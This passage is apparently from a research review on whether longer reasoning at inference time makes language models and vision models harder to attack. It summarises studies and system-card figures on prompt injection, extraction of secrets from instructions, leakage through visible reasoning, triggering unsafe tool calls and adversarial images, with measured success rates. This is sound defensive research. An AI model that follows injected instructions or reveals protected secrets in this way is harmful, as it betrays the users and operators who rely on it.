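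An attacker can also try to make a model waste its reasoning, and in a few cases the automated attacker discovered this tactic by itself. At every requested effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of items where the model reasoned longest than on items with a typical amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think the models were stuck in unproductive loops. The items may also have been harder, which could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. Asking for more reasoning helps on average, but a long chain of reasoning on a particular item is not evidence that the answer is safe.

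The content of a model's reasoning also matters. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. Zaremba and colleagues did not try to teach the models to use their reasoning well. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they call their approach "the most naive thing" and suggest such training as future work.

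### A replication on open models

Outside researchers couldn't fully check these results, because OpenAI has not released the weights of o1-preview or o1-mini. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When a model reached its budget, they made it stop reasoning and answer. If it tried to stop sooner, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

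The prompt injection test used 500 items. Each contained a task, some data, and an unrelated question planted in the data, and the model passed if it ignored the question. The robustness of QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, rose from about 35% with 100 tokens to about 75% with 16,000. In another test, attackers tried to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions, and its robustness rose from about 60% to 80%.

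Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. The harmful requests also came with no rule to follow, whereas the prompts in the injection and secret-keeping tests spelled one out. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains on those tests mainly to the explicit rules, which fits the view that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has.

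This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence about strong attackers, because Wu and colleagues used straightforward attacks and did not adapt them to each model. A budget of 100 tokens also interrupts a model in the middle of its reasoning, so part of the gain from larger budgets may come from letting it finish.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

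All these results are based only on the model's final answer. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning by itself, counting a failure whenever it contained forbidden content. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. As R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% on prompt injection and by roughly 60 points on keeping a secret. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points.

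They explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose that each token of the reasoning has at least some small chance p of being forbidden, whatever came before it. Then the chance that at least one forbidden token appears in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The assumption about p is strong, because once a model has decided to ignore a planted question, the chance that it answers the question later in its reasoning may be close to zero. Without the assumption, the argument shows only that adding text can't remove a forbidden token that has already appeared. That is true of any text, so the measurements are the main evidence for the reversal.

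Wu and colleagues caution that the harm depends on what the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer or action. If a model answers the planted question in its reasoning but not in its reply, that counts as a failure here, though the attacker has gained nothing. If the attacker wants a secret, however, seeing it in the reasoning is enough. The same is true of dangerous instructions, even if the model refuses in its final answer.

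Hiding the reasoning reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. In a competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Some newer models can also use tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can cause harm before the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attempt to trigger an unsafe call when it had 100 tokens to reason with, but only about 87% of attempts when it had 8,000. The models had no real tools, and Wu and colleagues call for the same test on commercial models that have them.

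## Whether reasoning avoids the limits of adversarial training

Zaremba and colleagues present longer reasoning as a way to avoid several weaknesses of older methods. Adversarial training requires developers to anticipate the attack and often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and larger models are not reliably more robust. Reasoning does better in each respect, though usually by less than this contrast suggests, and it helps least against strong attacks.

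### What a defender must know in advance

Adversarial training requires specifying the changes an attacker might make. For images, a perturbation budget does this. Zaremba and colleagues point out that for text, a safety policy may settle whether a particular rewording changes the right answer, but nobody can search all possible rewordings in advance. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, so attackers look for ones that the training didn't cover.

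In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how well adversarial training carries over to other attacks. They turned open language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then trained them against an attack that uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a message. The models also became more robust to a weaker attack of a different design. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker put the tokens nine tenths of the way through the message, but no model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the start, so the robustness they learned seems partly specific to where the tokens appeared in training.

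A reasoning model can compare any input with a rule, so it needs the rule but not examples of an attack. Zaremba and colleagues set four conditions for a safe response. Their work addresses only one, the model's ability to apply its rules, and they say it doesn't completely solve even that. But adversarial training struggles most with this condition, because attackers look for inputs unlike those in the training data.

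The experiments also gave the models some advance knowledge. The markers in the arithmetic prompts showed where the attack would be, but not what it would contain. Someone who asks a model to summarise a web page can't mark the attacker's sentences, so the web-page test is closer to real use. In the tests on harmful requests, the models relied on policies they had learned in safety training.

### What robustness costs

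On CIFAR-10, TRADES improved robustness but lowered natural accuracy by about ten points. Longer reasoning usually improves a model's ordinary answers, which is the clearest advantage Zaremba and colleagues claim for it.

The advantage may be smaller for text than for images. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unattacked messages usually stayed the same or rose during adversarial training. Adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computation as pretraining also cut one attack's success rate against the spam classifiers from 50% to less than 10%. However, these classifiers only had to choose between two answers, and a chatbot's answers can get worse in many more ways.

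Adversarial training uses extra compute once, during training, whereas longer reasoning uses it on every query. However, operators can adjust the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more when the stakes are high, which is impossible with robustness fixed in training. But the operator has to recognise those cases, and a planted instruction on an ordinary web page comes without warning.

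Models that reason for longer should also require more computation to attack, because the attacker has to run the model to test each attempt. Howe and colleagues found that larger models always took more computation to attack for the same reason. An attacker could avoid this by developing the attack on a model that takes less computation to run and then transferring it.

### Model size and the "safetywashing" objection

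Larger models are better at most tasks, but Howe and colleagues found that they were not consistently more robust. They tested models without safety training, ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, their attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

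In one family of safety-trained chat models, the larger models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each training example. If they are right, size makes safety training more effective but does not protect a model by itself.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared existing models instead. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on standard benchmarks, then checked whether the more capable models did better on safety tests. On three sets of jailbreaks, the more capable models did slightly worse, with correlations between −28% and −43%. Correlations with training computation were weaker, between −9% and −23%. The models differed in their safety training as well as their size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

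Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. Zaremba and colleagues accept that their work is open to this charge, because longer reasoning improves capability. They reply that robustness on their datasets is not inherently tied to capability, since Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two on similar datasets. If longer reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks but greater size does not, the two ways of adding computation must differ.

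This is a good reply for the jailbreak tests, but it doesn't work for ImageNet-A, one of the 2025 paper's image sets. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and no attacker has altered them. Ren and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between accuracy on these photographs and on ordinary ImageNet. The vision model's improvement on ImageNet-A is therefore mostly evidence of better image recognition.

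Ren and colleagues recommend judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, because researchers can then work on problems that scale won't fix. Longer reasoning would meet that standard if the results on text hold for strong attacks. Ren and colleagues also warn that more capable models know more that could help someone build weapons, so a model that is harder to trick may still be more dangerous overall.

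It also matters how fast each side gains from extra computation. Howe and colleagues measured attack and adversarial training in the same units, and found that when both sides doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size they studied. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. There is no such comparison for reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in prompt length, attempts or optimisation steps, so their results don't show who gains when both sides use more computation.

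### Reasoning about attacked images

Images allow the most direct comparison with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. They also used special prompting, which they had avoided in the text tests. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. Nobody had adapted the attack to o1, and an attack that was adapted would presumably have succeeded more often.

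Some of that small gain may have nothing to do with robustness, because more reasoning also improved the model's accuracy on the original photographs.

McDonald and colleagues offer an explanation in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. A model reasons about an image through its internal representation of it, so if the attack corrupts that representation, the reasoning starts from false information. In one example, a model without adversarial training described an attacked photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only the description, classified the image as "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Across the image set, increasing Claude's reasoning effort didn't help when the descriptions came from this model. With descriptions from an adversarially trained model, Claude at low effort was more accurate than o1 had been at its highest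 effort.

They propose that extra computation helps more when the contents of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. If so, adversarial training should make reasoning at inference time more useful. They tested this on three related vision-language models. The first had no adversarial training. The second had an image encoder with light adversarial training, using a budget of 2/255. The third had adversarial training throughout, on web-scale data, with a budget of 8/255. Each model chose among 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the image in a chain of thought.

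| Adversarial training | Original images, direct answer | Original images, chain of thought | Attacked images, direct answer | Attacked images, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, the gain from chain of thought rises from 6.5 points to 9.5 and then 11, as the hypothesis predicts. But with 200 images, these gains are only 13, 19 and 22 images, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues count the first gain, which had a p-value of 0.042, as not significant because they chose a threshold of 0.01 instead of the more common 0.05.

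The comparison with the original images is more convincing. For the model without adversarial training, the attack roughly halved the benefit of chain of thought, from 12.5 points to 6.5. The two adversarially trained models kept their full benefit. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, also lost about five points of benefit under attack, so their size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training.

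The table also shows that adversarial training still reduces accuracy on original images when models reason. When both models use chain of thought, the heavily trained model is 9.5 points less accurate than the model without adversarial training. With chain of thought, the heavily trained model is slightly more accurate than the other model without it, so reasoning can make up for the loss, but it would help an ordinary model at least as much. McDonald and colleagues suggest adversarial training mainly for security applications.

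These three models were not reasoning models, so McDonald and colleagues also tested one that was, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Thousands of tokens of reasoning gave it little extra robustness until the researchers adversarially trained its image encoder, after which the gains were significant. Some versions of the encoder, however, were more robust from the start and gained less from reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already produced most of the available improvement in those cases.

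### White-box attacks on images

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the first three models with PGD, using a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. The attacker tried to make a model misreport the shape, colour or texture of an object, for example by calling a football a cube. Without added computation, the attack needed an average of 6.2 steps against the model with no adversarial training and 25.4 against the heavily trained one. With the most added computation, these averages rose to 7.4 and 63.2.

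However, the added computation came from repeating text in the prompt, not from reasoning. In the football example, the prompt included a sentence describing the ball as round and told the model to trust this text if the image conflicted with it. The researchers included the sentence up to five times. The first copy raised the heavily trained model's figure from 25.4 steps to 50.8, and four more copies added only 12.4. Two thirds of the improvement thus came from giving the model the answer, and the rest from extra computation on the same information.

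The budget was also large enough that successful attacks on the heavily trained model made the ball look like a cube, so "cube" was no longer clearly a wrong answer. With a smaller budget of 16/255, the attack never succeeded against this model within 100 steps. The lightly trained model had gained little at the larger budget, but at 16/255 it went from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the idea that extra computation helps when the attacked image stays close to the training data.

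In another test, the attacker tried to make the models repeat an insult written in the image, and the prompt told them not to let text in the image influence their answers. This rule made the model with heavy adversarial training harder to attack, but it made the model without adversarial training easier to attack. The effect largely depended on the researchers writing the start of each answer, but it shows that a model can be unable to apply a clear rule in its prompt to an attacked image.

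### Evidence from newer models

Many tests of newer language models compare results with reasoning on and off. Anthropic included several in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table gives the success rates of prompt injection attacks, first with extended thinking and then without it. The attackers adapted to the models, and Anthropic had turned off its additional safeguards.

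| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 17.5% | 70.0% / 87.5% |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 17.8% / 20.0% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 41.8% / 19.0% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% / 85.7% | 78.6% / 85.7% | 92.9% / 92.9% |
| Browser use, 10 attempts | 2.1% / 2.8% | 18.8% / 16.2% | 54.2% / 49.4% |

Thinking helped in most of these comparisons, but it made Sonnet 4.5 more than twice as vulnerable to a single attempt in computer use and made both older models somewhat more vulnerable in the browser. Some of the differences are tiny: the computer-use figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that 78.6% and 85.7% differ by one goal.

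In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used attacks that had already worked on several models, thinking made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic could not see the test scenarios and did not find the cause. It said this result differed from those for earlier Claude models, which thinking had made more robust, but its own browser results suggest that thinking made Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 less robust.

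Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks in computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time with thinking and 0.39% without. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.0% with thinking and 14.4% without. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports that 4 of 23 injections succeeded against the model sarvam-105b with thinking and 7 of 24 without, but the success rate was higher with thinking in one of the experiment's two phases and lower in the other.

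*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that thinking made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly every setting. The researchers suggest that thinking made the model better at carrying out the attacker's instructions but no better at recognising them. The 2025 arithmetic tests had shown a mild form of this, when a little reasoning helped the model used in those tests work out the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

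Changes between models have often mattered more than thinking. In the browser test, the attack success rate without thinking fell from 16.2% for Opus 4.5 to 2.8% for Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These improvements must come largely from something other than the thinking setting, most likely training.

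An attack success rate of zero can also reflect a weak attacker. On an earlier version of Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 28.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without thinking and never with thinking. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, and this attacker succeeded 85.7% of the time without thinking and 78.6% with thinking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion about language-model defences in general, after stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.
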